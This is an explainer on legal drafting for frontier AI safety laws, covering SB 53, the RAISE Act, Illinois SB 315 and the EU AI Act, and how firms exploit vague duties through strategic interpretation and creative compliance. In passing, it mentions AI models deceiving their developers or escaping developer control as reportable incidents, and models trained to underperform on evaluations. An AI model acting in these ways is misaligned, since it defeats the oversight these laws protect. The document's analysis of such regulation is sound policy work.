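# How firms exploit ambiguous wording in law, and how to draft AI safety duties that resist it

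## What a legal duty consists of, and where its wording can give way

A legal duty is a requirement that a person or company do something or refrain from doing it. Legislatures write duties in ordinary language, which can often be read in more than one way. When a company and its lawyers find two defensible readings, the company has a reason to prefer the one that costs less to follow. Such readings have weakened privacy, environmental and financial statutes, sometimes through a single verb or exception.

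This problem now affects artificial intelligence because legislators have begun to impose duties on developers of "frontier" models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems. California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. New York followed with the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) and Illinois with SB 315. The European Union's AI Act also contains rules for general-purpose models. The New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until 1 January 2027, so most of the evidence about their weak points comes from their text and from how similar wording has fared elsewhere.

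### The parts of a duty

Here is a made-up duty of the kind these laws contain:

> A developer must report a serious incident involving its model to the regulator within 72 hours of confirming it, unless the developer reasonably judges that the public is not at risk. The penalty for failing to report is up to $1 million per violation.

A lawyer can find something to dispute in each of the duty's seven parts, even though its firm verb, deadline in hours and fine make it seem clear at first.

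| Part | Words in the sample | A question about them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who | "A developer" | Does a company that retrains someone else's model count? |
| When | "within 72 hours of confirming it" | What counts as confirming, and whose knowledge matters, an engineer's or the board's? |
| Verb | "must" | Clear as it stands. Would "should", or "must seek to", still bind anyone? |
| Required act | "report a serious incident" | How bad is serious? Is a one-line email a report? |
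| Exception | "unless [...] the public is not at risk" | At risk today, or ever? |
| Decision-maker | "the developer reasonably judges" | Can the regulator overrule a judgement that was reasonable but wrong? |
| Sanction | "up to $1 million per violation" | Is a report three weeks late one violation or twenty-one? |

The parts of a duty also depend on each other. "Must" is among the strongest modal verbs (the words that set a provision's force), but here it has no effect until the developer confirms the incident, and the developer decides when that is. A firm can therefore avoid reporting by never finishing its investigation. Lawyers can call this a discretionary trigger, because the event that brings the duty into effect depends on somebody's judgement, in this case that of the firm that would rather not report.

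### Kinds of unclear wording

"Ambiguity" in everyday speech covers several different faults, and a cure for one may do nothing for another.

A vague word clearly applies to some cases but has no clear boundary. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) makes a model's deception of its developer reportable only if, among other conditions, the episode demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Honest engineers could disagree about whether a given increase in risk was material.

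Some words have two clear meanings, and the reader can't tell which one applies. "Deploying" a model, for example, can mean releasing it to customers or using it inside the company. Drafters usually resolve this kind of ambiguity with a definition, as California's did by defining "deploy" as making the model available to a third party.

Silence is the absence of any words on the point. The penalty clause of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), sets a maximum "per violation" but gives no method for counting violations, so it is unclear whether a late report is one violation or a new one each day. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap for late incident reports, although it charges $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file a required disclosure statement. A defence lawyer would argue that New York's drafters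 could have set a daily penalty for late incident reports too if they had wanted one.

The other two faults, unclear sentence structure and delegated judgement, both appear in a provision that all three states share. The largest developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from in-house use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. In California the developer specifies that other schedule, which leaves the judgement to the regulated firm, subject only to the word "reasonable". New York changed a few words so that the developer requests a schedule and the state office must agree to it. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in its engrossed version (the text as it left its first chamber), has the developer specify the schedule and communicate it in writing "with written updates, as appropriate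 and agreed upon by the Agency". The sentence structure leaves unclear whether the agency must agree to the schedule or only to the updates.

### Strategic interpretation, avoision and plain violation

Suppose that a developer's model leaks customers' passwords for an afternoon, and that the sample duty above is in force.

A developer that decides "serious incident" means physical injury, and so files nothing, is using strategic interpretation, which means choosing the defensible reading of a law that burdens the firm least. Another developer accepts that the leak was serious, but it has moved all its investigations to an outside contractor and told the contractor to send back drafts but never a final finding, so the developer never "confirms" anything. This is avoision, conduct that complies with a law's wording while defeating its purpose. The term comes from writing on tax and blends "avoidance"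 and "evasion". A developer that confirms the leak, has no argument that it was minor or harmless, and still does not report it has broken the law.

The strategic reader takes the facts as they are and picks a meaning, while a firm engaged in avoision accepts the meaning and rearranges the facts to escape the duty. Avoision differs from ordinary lawful avoidance because it leaves in place the danger that worried the legislature. A company that decides not to build a frontier model also escapes the duty, but nobody minds, because without the model that danger doesn't arise.

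These categories can be hard to separate in practice. A court might treat the contractor arrangement as a sham and hold that the developer had confirmed the leak all along, which would make the avoision a violation. Drafters still have reason to distinguish the categories, because each calls for a different response. Better definitions and official guidance help against strategic interpretation. They can backfire against avoision, since an avoider can learn from a precise text exactly what to arrange, so drafters tend to use an anti-avoidance clause (a provision that disregards arrangements made to escape the law) or a broad backstop duty that applies when the specific one does not fit. Wording hardly matters for plain violation, which is controlled through detection and penalties.

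### Why drafters leave language open

Some gaps are mistakes, but many are deliberate. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025), a paper mainly about written principles for AI systems, draws on legal scholarship to give one political reason for them. When a statute can bear several meanings, each drafter can focus on the one they prefer, and is therefore more willing to vote for it than for a precise version.

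Something similar happened to outside audits in California. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, reports that a requirement to retain a third-party evaluator was added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text. The final text instead requires a developer's published framework to describe, among other things, how the developer "approaches" using third parties to assess catastrophic risk. A developer could arguably comply by stating that it uses none.

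A more respectable motive for leaving wording open is that technology changes. He and colleagues mention the value of flexibility when circumstances are uncertain, and *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three state laws, applies this idea to AI. It argues that detailed rules would lag behind the technology, so a law does better to start by requiring developers to disclose what they do.

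Drafters may also not know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes an "evidence dilemma": legislators risk entrenching ineffective policies if they act early and leaving society exposed if they wait. On this account, SB 53 deliberately leaves the design of risk management to the companies because they hold much of the expertise. It also makes them disclose the evidence behind their practices, so that later policy can draw on that evidence and, at least in principle, replace the open wording.

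Broad standards, however, take a lot of work to interpret and are hard to enforce, as He and colleagues also note. Lawyers in 2026 can also exploit a gap that a legislator left to accommodate the technology of 2030.

### When a narrow reading is fair

A firm can read a legal duty narrowly in good faith. People are entitled to know what the law requires before the state punishes them for breaking it. American courts enforce this principle through the void-for-vagueness doctrine, which requires a law to be clear enough to guide behaviour and prevent arbitrary enforcement. Courts use the doctrine most often in criminal cases, so it offers less protection against civil penalties like those in the frontier AI laws, but firms facing those penalties have the same claim to fair notice.

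The voting argument also supports the firm. If part of a legislature voted for a provision because it could be read modestly, a company that adopts that reading is following one of the bargains the legislators actually struck. A firm also has practical reasons not to give every duty its widest reading, since it would pay for things its competitors do not and might overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. The three state laws make some allowance for honest error. Their bans on materially false or misleading statements exempt statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances.

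The claim is weaker in California than in New York. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it liberally to carry out its purposes, so a developer there has had fair warning that the narrowest reading may lose. New York's RAISE Act has no such sentence. The claim is also weaker for a firm that lobbied for the loose wording and later complains of poor notice. It is stronger for a firm that is open about its reading. If a developer writes to the regulator to explain that it takes "serious" to mean physical injury, the state has a chance to object, which it lacks if the developer keeps that view in a confidential legal memo.

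### The four frontier AI laws

| Law | Whom it covers | Main demands | Who enforces it | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation |
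| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | The same | Much the same, but with incident reports within 72 hours and a disclosure statement on file with the state | Attorney General, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can write rules | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, from 1 January 2027 | The same | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Attorney General, with the state emergency management agency receiving reports | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
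| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with systemic risk | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; for systemic risk also evaluation, mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

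SB 53 centres on the frontier AI framework, a document in which a large developer describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The act defines that risk, roughly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. Only listed kinds of incident count, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control. SB 53 is the slimmed-down successor to SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the new bill dropped SB 1047's mandatory shutdown capability, yearly third-party audits and 72-hour reporting window.

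New York amended its RAISE Act after the governor signed it in December 2025, so older summaries of it are now wrong. According to *The new frontier*, by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, the signature was conditional on an amendment, which the legislature took up in January 2026 and which became law in March. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment replaced a compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. The amendment also removed a ban on developers releasing a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm".

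Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that Illinois was the first state to require independent audits. The governor signed SB 315, which contains the requirement, on 6 July 2026. In the engrossed bill, the duty to publish and follow a framework also starts only in 2028.

The three states share most of their definitions almost word for word, so they also share the weak spots, and litigants in New York and Illinois will cite a California court's reading of a phrase. One weak spot is a mismatch between who has the duty and who can be penalized. All three texts require every frontier developer to report critical safety incidents, but the penalty clause for failing to report covers only large ones. A company with a frontier model and $400 million in revenue must therefore report, but it faces no fine under that clause if it doesn't, though other laws may still apply.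 The fines are small even for large developers. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, and a smaller share for larger companies.

The maximum European penalty, by contrast, grows with the company once turnover passes €500 million, because the 3% figure is then the higher one and sets the limit. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), a law firm's client alert, explains that the duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but that the AI Office only gained its powers to investigate and fine on 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply. The Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*, delayed the main requirements for "high-risk"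 AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the enforcement date for general-purpose models. A voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which includes a chapter on safety and security, gives providers a detailed way to show that they meet the act's more general duties.

Federal law has not displaced the state acts. Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation in 2025 but dropped it. That December, President Trump signed an executive order creating a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House recommended a federal statute that would preempt them, according to CSIS. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself, and Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in June that federal legislation had stalled in Congress (*Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). There was still no comprehensive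 federal AI law on 26 October 2026, according to *Who gets to regulate AI?* on Addicting Info, a small explainer site. Two weeks later, Ziosi and co-authors were advising California on how to implement SB 53. New federal law could quickly displace SB 53, which by its own terms does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

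## Deciding how precise the duty should be

Drafters of a safety duty must decide how much of its content to fix in the text and how much to leave for later. A rule fixes the content in advance, as in "report within 72 hours". A standard, such as "take reasonable care", leaves a regulator or court to decide what it requires in each case. Most duties mix the two. For example, "report a serious incident within 72 hours" combines a standard ("serious") with a rule (the 72-hour deadline).

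*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats the choice between a precise rule and a vaguer standard as a question of when to work out what the law requires. With a speed limit, officials decide once, before anyone drives, how fast is too fast on a given road. With a ban on "excessive speed", each driver has to guess, and a court decides afterwards, one case at a time. A rule therefore takes more work to write but less to follow and apply, so it is more likely to be worth writing when the same question comes up often.

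That reasoning applies differently to different parts of a frontier AI law. It seems to weigh against a precise rule for when a model is safe to release, since few companies train frontier models and each new one may raise new questions. But how many days a company has to file a report is the same question every time, so a legislature can answer it once.

Kaplow also separated timing from complexity. A rule can be crude (one speed limit everywhere) or elaborate (a different limit for each road, vehicle and kind of weather). A drafter who finds a rule too crude can add conditions before giving up on rules.

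### What makes a duty precise

Colin Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) divides precision into three qualities. A provision is transparent if its words have well-defined meanings that its audience shares. It is accessible if people can apply it to a real situation without great effort, and congruent if it produces the behaviour the policymaker wanted.

Diver gives the example of a regulator who wants airline pilots to retire once the expected cost of the accidents they might cause exceeds the cost of finding and training replacements. Diver drafts this policy in three ways. A drafter of AI law could do the same with a duty to keep models from helping people build biological weapons. The AI versions below are made up.

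| Type of draft | Diver's pilots | AI equivalent | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple rule | Nobody may fly a commercial plane after turning 60 | Nobody may release a model that scores above 50% on a named biology test | Often gives the wrong result |
| Standard | Nobody may fly who poses an unreasonable risk of an accident | Nobody may release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of helping to build a weapon | People disagree about what it forbids |
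| Complex rule | Nobody may fly whose age, experience, eyesight, blood pressure and so on match a disqualifying entry in a set of tables | The same, with tables of scores on forty tests, by type of release and safeguard | Hard to apply |

The age limit for pilots is clear, but it grounds healthy pilots of 61 and may leave unfit ones of 55 in the air. A cutoff based on a single test score would misclassify models in the same way. Unlike the age limit, it could also be evaded, because a developer can train a model to do badly on the test.

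Diver doubts that a fourth draft could avoid these trade-offs. An exception for fit older pilots would have to define fitness. "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while a weightlifting test is clear but has little to do with flying. Listing the factors that make a risk unreasonable doesn't help much either, unless the drafter also says how much each one counts.

A phrase's clarity depends on who reads it. If every pilot understood "unreasonable risk" to mean flying when over 60, the standard would be as clear as an explicit age limit. AI engineers don't yet agree on what makes a risk unreasonable, though they might come to.

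To choose between drafts, Diver compares how well people would comply with each, how often it would give the wrong result, and how much effort it would take to make and apply. For frontier AI, these considerations conflict. Clear wording matters most where violations are harmful and easy to hide, as with overfishing, and a company can easily hide an incident on its own servers. Flexible wording works better where wrong results are very harmful, and wrongly clearing a dangerous model could be disastrous. Agencies with many cases have reason to prefer precise rules, which take less effort to apply, but that effort matters less with so few companies to watch.

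Making the law also takes more time and effort when more people have to agree on it, so a legislature may adopt a standard even where a rule would work better.

Diver also observed that policymakers tend to write looser standards for granting licences than for forbidding acts, partly because a licence depends on a prediction. Assessing a model before release requires a similar prediction, even under a law with no licences. Diver concluded overall that the right degree of precision varies from provision to provision. This suggests deciding separately how precise the deadline, the required act and the exception should be.

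### Creative compliance with exact rules

British employers and employees pay national insurance contributions on wages. Financial firms used to avoid them by paying part of staff salaries in shares, which were exempt. The government then extended the charge to any commodity traded on a recognised exchange, so firms switched to fine wine. No recognised exchange traded wine, but staff could turn it into cash at once. McBarnet (2001), in *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem*, calls this "creative compliance", in effect another name for avoision.

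Doreen McBarnet and Christopher Whelan's research on company accounts describes a more elaborate case, the "orphan subsidiary" of the 1980s. A parent company had to include its subsidiaries' debts and losses in its own accounts. Under the Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. So A would take exactly half the shares and its bank the other half. Each appointed half the directors, but A's directors had twice as many votes as the bank's. A could then win every vote without controlling who sat on the board, and could leave B's borrowing out of its accounts.

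The authorities had contributed to this. In 1981 they successfully prosecuted directors for including in their group accounts a company they had not finished acquiring. The directors argued that they already controlled it in substance and that the accounts were true and fair. After the case, the Department of Trade told companies to follow the legal definitions strictly. Companies with orphan subsidiaries could then argue that the law required them to leave those subsidiaries out.

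Parliament responded in 1989 with a much broader test, based on whether the parent actually exercised control, and deliberately refused to define it further. Firms responded by setting up joint ventures in which two companies each held half. They claimed that neither company exercised control, so the venture appeared in neither company's accounts.

A new accounting standard that required companies to report the substance of their transactions did little better. It took nine years and four drafts to write, partly because critics called it too vague. Companies demanded guidance on how it would apply, and some then treated the detailed examples as new rules to work around. By 2001 the enforcement panel had used the standard once, against a small company. McBarnet and Whelan thought officials were holding back, in part because losing in court could weaken their powers.

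This evidence comes from interviews and individual schemes, so it can show how firms get round both exact rules and broad principles, but not which of the two fails more often. McBarnet doubts that any change of wording will be enough while firms and their advisers treat the law as raw material to work on.

John Braithwaite, an Australian criminologist, was more hopeful about broad wording in "Rules and Principles" (*Australian Journal of Legal Philosophy*, 2002). He argued that principles can give more certainty than rules in complex, changing fields where a lot of money is at stake, because each new rule there adds another boundary to argue about and a well-advised firm can look for gaps between the rules. For simple, stable activities, he accepted the usual view that rules give more certainty.

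Braithwaite preferred to combine broad principles with detailed rules. Duff explains in *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* that the principles can then guide officials and courts when a scheme fits the words of a tax law but defeats its purpose. Braithwaite thought this combination would give even more certainty if the principles were binding and the detailed rules were only guidance. The European Union's AI Act and its voluntary Code of Practice come close to this arrangement.

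Nursing homes provide some evidence for favouring broad principles over detailed rules. Australia replaced hundreds of detailed rules, including a minimum floor area per resident, with broad requirements such as a "homelike environment". The homes improved measurably, according to a Star Tribune review of *The Rule of Nobody*, a book by the American lawyer and campaigner Philip Howard. However, an inspector can learn a lot about a nursing home by walking round it and talking to residents, whereas few officials could judge the safety of a frontier model so directly.

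### How companies fill in a vague duty

Firms can also weaken a vague law without looking for loopholes. The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it did not clearly define discrimination. Talking About Organizations' *Organizations and Law* summarizes a 1992 article by the sociologist Lauren Edelman on the consequences. Employers had to work out for themselves what the word meant and how to measure compliance. Many created equal-opportunity offices and written procedures, which were visible signs of compliance whether or not they changed who got hired. In later work Edelman argued that judges had come to accept these offices and procedures as evidence of fair treatment.

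The managers who set up those offices may have been sincere, which makes this process harder to prevent than creative compliance. The same process could happen under frontier AI law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and the industry consists of a handful of companies. If most of them adopt a certain test because it is cheap, a court may later treat that test as the standard for good practice.

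A developer might even deliberately do too little. A later economics article that shares Kaplow's title, *Rules versus Standards*, points out that a regulator applying a standard will try to learn what compliance costs. A firm that is large relative to its market therefore has a reason to do less than it should now, in the hope of more lenient regulation in future. The article also says that rules spare firms the cost of guessing what compliance requires. Under a standard, a firm that aims too high wastes money, and one that aims too low has to pay for changes later.

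### Uncertainty can cause too much or too little compliance

Vagueness can make firms more careful as well as less. David Tweedie, who chaired the British board behind the accounting standard on substance, compared the new regime to a cross-eyed javelin thrower at the Olympics, who may not win but keeps the crowd on edge. McBarnet notes that firms may be more cautious when they can't predict how the rules will apply to them.

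Economic theory supports both possibilities. Richard Craswell and John Calfee explored them in *Some Effects of Uncertainty on Compliance with Legal Standards* (1984) and set out the mathematics in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985). In their model a firm chooses a level of risk, x. More risk brings the firm a benefit, B(x), and causes other people an expected harm, L(x). The best level for society is x\*, where a little more risk would add as much harm as benefit. A court will set a legal limit and make the firm pay for all the harm if x is above it. The firm doesn't know the limit when it acts, only the probability F(x) that the limit will turn out to be below x. Its expected gain is therefore:

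B(x) − F(x)L(x)

Now suppose the firm is at x\* and considers taking slightly more risk. The effect on its expected gain, per unit of extra risk, is:

[1 − F(x\*)] L′(x\*) − F′(x\*) L(x\*)

Here L′ is the rate at which harm rises with risk, and F′ is the rate at which the chance of liability rises with risk. The term before the minus sign is the extra harm multiplied by the chance that the firm escapes paying for it, which encourages the firm to take more risk. The term after it is the expected cost of being more likely to have to pay for all the harm, including the harm the firm would have caused anyway. If the second term is larger, the firm will be more cautious than is best for society.

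The penalty matters as much as the wording. If a court makes a firm pay only for the harm above the legal limit, a slight violation costs the firm almost nothing. The cost after the minus sign then drops out of the formula, so uncertainty can only cause too little compliance.

This invented example uses a fixed fine, which is closer to the capped penalties in frontier AI law. A developer that cares only about money must spend enough on safety testing to satisfy a court. The central estimate of what the court will demand is $10 million, and the fine for falling short is $15 million. The court's actual figure is equally likely to fall anywhere between 10 − w and 10 + w million dollars, so a larger w means a vaguer duty.

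| w | What the court might demand | Cost of being certain to comply | Cost of doing nothing | Developer spends |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | Exactly $10m | $10m | $15m | $10m |
| 2 | $8m to $12m | $12m | $15m | $12m |
| 4 | $6m to $14m | $14m | $15m | $14m |
| 6 | $4m to $16m | $16m | $15m | Nothing |

A little vagueness makes the developer spend more than the central estimate, and a lot makes it spend nothing. When w is 4, the first $6 million doesn't reduce the risk of a fine, because the court is certain to demand at least that much. Each further $1 million cuts the chance of a fine by one-eighth, which is worth about $1.9 million, so a developer that spends anything should spend the full $14 million. When w is 6, stopping halfway is still a bad idea, but removing all risk of a fine costs more than the fine itself. The developer switches from full spending to none at w = 5. The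 change is abrupt because the fine is all-or-nothing; if the fine grew steadily with the shortfall, spending would change gradually.

Now suppose that the state catches only 60% of violations. The expected penalty falls to $9 million. The developer would have to spend $10 million to avoid it, so it does nothing even when w is 0, and better drafting can't fix this.

SB 53 can put a developer in the same position. It caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so any duty that costs more than that to meet is cheaper to break once, even if detection is certain. The developer in the illustration would have to face more than ten maximum penalties before compliance became cheaper. Delaying a major release to finish promised safety work could also cost far more than $1 million. For a cheap duty, such as sending an incident report, the cap may be high enough to deter violations, and precise wording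 can then help.

Real companies also worry about their reputations and private lawsuits, and many managers obey the law because it is the law. Companies will therefore comply more than the model predicts. The model still gives a reason to check the penalty before spending months on the wording.

Firms, too, have a reason to dislike vague law. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (2017), which presents work by Scott Baker and Alex Raskolnikov, starts from the premise that regulators tend to pursue the worst violations. A firm that turns out to have exceeded the legal standard by a wide margin gets no extra reward, but one that turns out to have fallen far short can expect more trouble than one that narrowly missed. Greater uncertainty therefore increases a firm's possible losses but not its possible gains, so a company that asks for clearer law isn't necessarily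 trying to weaken it.

### Defensive reporting

Banks provide an example of excess compliance. American banks must report transactions when they know of, suspect or have reason to suspect certain crimes. *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"*, by the economist Előd Takáts, models banks that face fines for failing to report money laundering but not for reporting innocent customers. If the fines are too high, banks report transactions that are hardly suspicious, and investigators find it harder to pick out the real crimes. Reporting every transaction would help investigators no more than reporting none. Takáts found the American evidence consistent with the model and suggested lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

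This is only partly an argument against vague duties. A bank is unsure both what counts as having reason to suspect a customer and whether the customer is a criminal, and a better definition would not settle the second question.

The state AI laws create a similar imbalance, since a large developer can be penalized for a missing report but not for an honest, unnecessary one. Over-reporting seems less of a danger here than in banking, though. The fines are low for companies of this size, and a state office could read fifty needless reports from AI developers far more easily than investigators can read the millions that banks file. The problem would grow if legislators raised the fines sharply and left the definition of an incident loose.

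### Starting with principles and hardening them later

In their 2024 paper *From Principles to Rules*, Jonas Schuett and colleagues recommend that lawmakers first require frontier AI developers to follow high-level principles, with regulators closely overseeing how they do so. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing quickly, that many safety practices are new, and that developers are best placed to improve those practices. A detailed rule could therefore soon be out of date, and it could encourage box-ticking. They also recommend that governments urgently build up regulators' expertise in the meantime, and that the law should probably become more rule-based over time.

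The plan depends heavily on that oversight. Without it, developers would settle the meaning of the principles themselves, much as employers settled the meaning of discrimination. They would also have an incentive to hold back, as *Rules versus Standards* describes, because their early conduct would shape the later rules. Someone must also have the power to turn the principles into firmer rules. New York's new office can write rules, but California's act gives no agency a comparable general power, so much of the work there would fall to the legislature. British accountants needed nine years for one standard, which would be far too long for AI.

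But writing detailed rules now also has risks. Diver notes that amending a mistaken rule takes effort, and that the mistake does damage in the meantime. A law that named one biology test could leave developers optimising for that test even after better ones existed.

A narrow disclosure law avoids some of these difficulties by demanding less. The American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the state laws favours this approach as a starting point. "Publish your safety framework" is a fairly precise duty that officials can easily check, and a legislature can impose it without knowing which safeguards work. Because publishing is cheap, a modest penalty may be enough to enforce the duty.

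A duty to publish doesn't ensure that developers publish anything useful. A developer could comply with a page of generalities, or describe a dangerous practice accurately and carry on with it. SB 53 also requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. That makes the published promises more valuable, but it also gives developers a reason to make weaker ones.

### Matching the wording to each part of the duty

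A rule works best where the same question keeps coming up and the drafter already knows a good answer. Examples include filing deadlines, which office receives reports and how long a developer must keep its test records. A rule is also useful where incidents are easy to hide, because a developer that hides one shouldn't also be able to argue about whether the deadline had passed. But the rule should measure something a firm can't easily rearrange. A minimum number of testers, for instance, would lead some firms to give more people the title of tester.

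A standard is better for judging whether the safeguards on a new model are adequate, because nobody can list in advance all the facts that will matter. The state has more to do under a standard. It needs experts who can challenge a developer's judgement, and it should publish its decisions so that doubt about what the standard requires shrinks over time. The penalty also has to be large enough to work despite the doubt that remains. In the illustration above, a $15 million fine worked when w was 4 but failed when w was 6, although the court's average demand was the same.

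There is a strong case for combining specific rules with a general duty where the danger is serious and the firms have good lawyers. A testing law might require a large developer to run every test on an agency's current list before release, and also to take reasonable care to look for dangers that those tests would miss. The list would give developers fair notice of the minimum, and the agency could update it without a new statute. A developer that trained its model to pass the listed tests would still be subject to the general duty. However, an honest developer could pass every listed test and still not be sure that it had done enough.

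## Defining who is covered

Before arguing about what a duty requires, a company can argue that the duty does not apply to it. Frontier AI laws define who is covered mainly through thresholds, measured quantities above which the law applies. Even when the threshold is an exact number such as 10^26, two honest people can measure the same company and get different results if the law doesn't specify what to count.

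### The choices behind a threshold

A drafter has to settle what to measure, over what unit and what period, who does the measuring, and who may change the number later. California and the European Union made these choices for their most demanding AI duties:

| Choice | California SB 53 | EU AI Act, models with systemic risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What to measure | Training compute above 10^26 operations, and revenue above $500 million | Training compute above 10^25 operations |
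| Unit | One model for compute; the developer and its affiliates for revenue | One model |
| Period | All of the model's training; the preceding calendar year for revenue | All training before release |
| Who measures | The developer | The provider, which must notify the European Commission |
| Who may change the number | The legislature | The European Commission |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), prepared at the governor's request, sorts thresholds by whether they measure the company (such as its number of employees), the resources used to build a model (such as compute), the model's abilities, or its impact (such as its number of users). The report advises drafters to start from the law's purpose and then check what can be measured in time. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but can test a model's abilities only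 once the model exists and count its users only after release. A threshold based on users therefore can't support a duty to guard a model during training.

Compute is convenient for this reason, but it predicts risk poorly. It leaves out how widely a model spreads, and better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that compute should serve at most as a first filter that is easy to apply. They also warn against letting companies decide alone whether a law covers them, because an earlier New York AI law allowed this and few companies complied. Outsiders can repeat a test on a released model, but they need access to computing records to check training compute.

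### Apple's three browsers and five app stores

The EU's Digital Markets Act puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", large companies whose services connect businesses with their customers. The European Commission presumes a company is a gatekeeper if it meets several thresholds. The company needs EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one. It must also offer the same service in at least three member states, and that service must have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

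Apple easily passes the financial test, but the user thresholds apply to each service separately, so it was better off with several small services than with one large one. In July 2023 it told the Commission that Safari was three browsers, one each for the iPhone, iPad and Mac, and that the App Store was five stores, one each for those devices, the Apple Watch and Apple TV. Apple said only the iPhone versions met the thresholds. It would be a gatekeeper either way, but on its reading the duties would not apply to the other versions.

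The argument had some basis in the text because, under an annex to the act, companies must treat services as distinct if people or businesses use them for different purposes. The European Commission's *Cases DMA.100013 Apple* (2023), the decision that designated Apple a gatekeeper, sets out Apple's evidence. Safari had a sidebar on the iPad and Mac but not on the iPhone, and people browsed different content on each device. The app stores had catalogues of different sizes and gave different search results.

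The Commission replied that these were mostly differences between the devices. On all of them, people use Safari to reach web pages and the App Store to get apps. The Commission also cited Apple's developer agreements, which referred to a single "App Store", and Apple's website, which advertised the browser with the words "Same Safari. Different device".

Apple did persuade the Commission that it had five separate operating systems. The Commission had at first regarded the iPhone and iPad systems as one, but it accepted that Apple built each system to control one kind of device. Using the same purpose test, the Commission counted one browser and five operating systems, so a company that argues for a smaller unit may be right.

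Apple challenged the decision on the app stores but not on Safari. The General Court (2026), the EU's second-highest court, rejected its argument on 8 July. The judges held that the act's definition of an app store doesn't depend on the device or operating system. Apple had shown that people used the stores to different extents and for different apps, but they used every store for the same purpose, to get software from developers.

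AI developers could raise the same kind of dispute, because thresholds for "a model" depend on where one model ends and another begins. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found no consistent boundary between a model and the larger system around it. It proposes that a model consists of its trained parameters and architecture, while a system adds components such as an interface. That definition would help settle whether a new filter changes the model, but not whether two sets of parameters that share most of their training are two models or two versions of one.

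### Zalando's user count

The Digital Services Act, another EU law, puts heavier duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Zalando, a German fashion retailer, sells its own stock and lets outside sellers trade on its site. Only the outside sellers' trade makes it a "platform" under the act. The Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people a month. Zalando claimed about 30 million, a figure it based on the value of the outside sellers' sales.

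The General Court sided with the Commission on 3 September 2025. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025), the act counts people who have been exposed to outside sellers' information, whether or not they buy anything. Products offered by both Zalando and an outside seller had a single page, and shoppers learned who the seller was only after choosing a size or similar detail. Zalando couldn't separate the people who had seen outside sellers' information from those who hadn't, so the Commission could count them all.

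Zalando's complaint about fair notice deserves some weight. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, its chief executive told the Financial Times that the Commission had counted Zalando's visitors but other companies' users. The court rejected Zalando's argument about legal certainty, but after the ruling the company said that the method of counting was still uncertain (MLex, *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA*, 2025). Zalando appealed on 13 November 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*), and the appeal appears to be pending. It planned to challenge both the definition used for counting users and the burden of proof (Brandstätter, *Zalando to argue EU court used ‘flawed definition’ in DSA ruling*, 2025).

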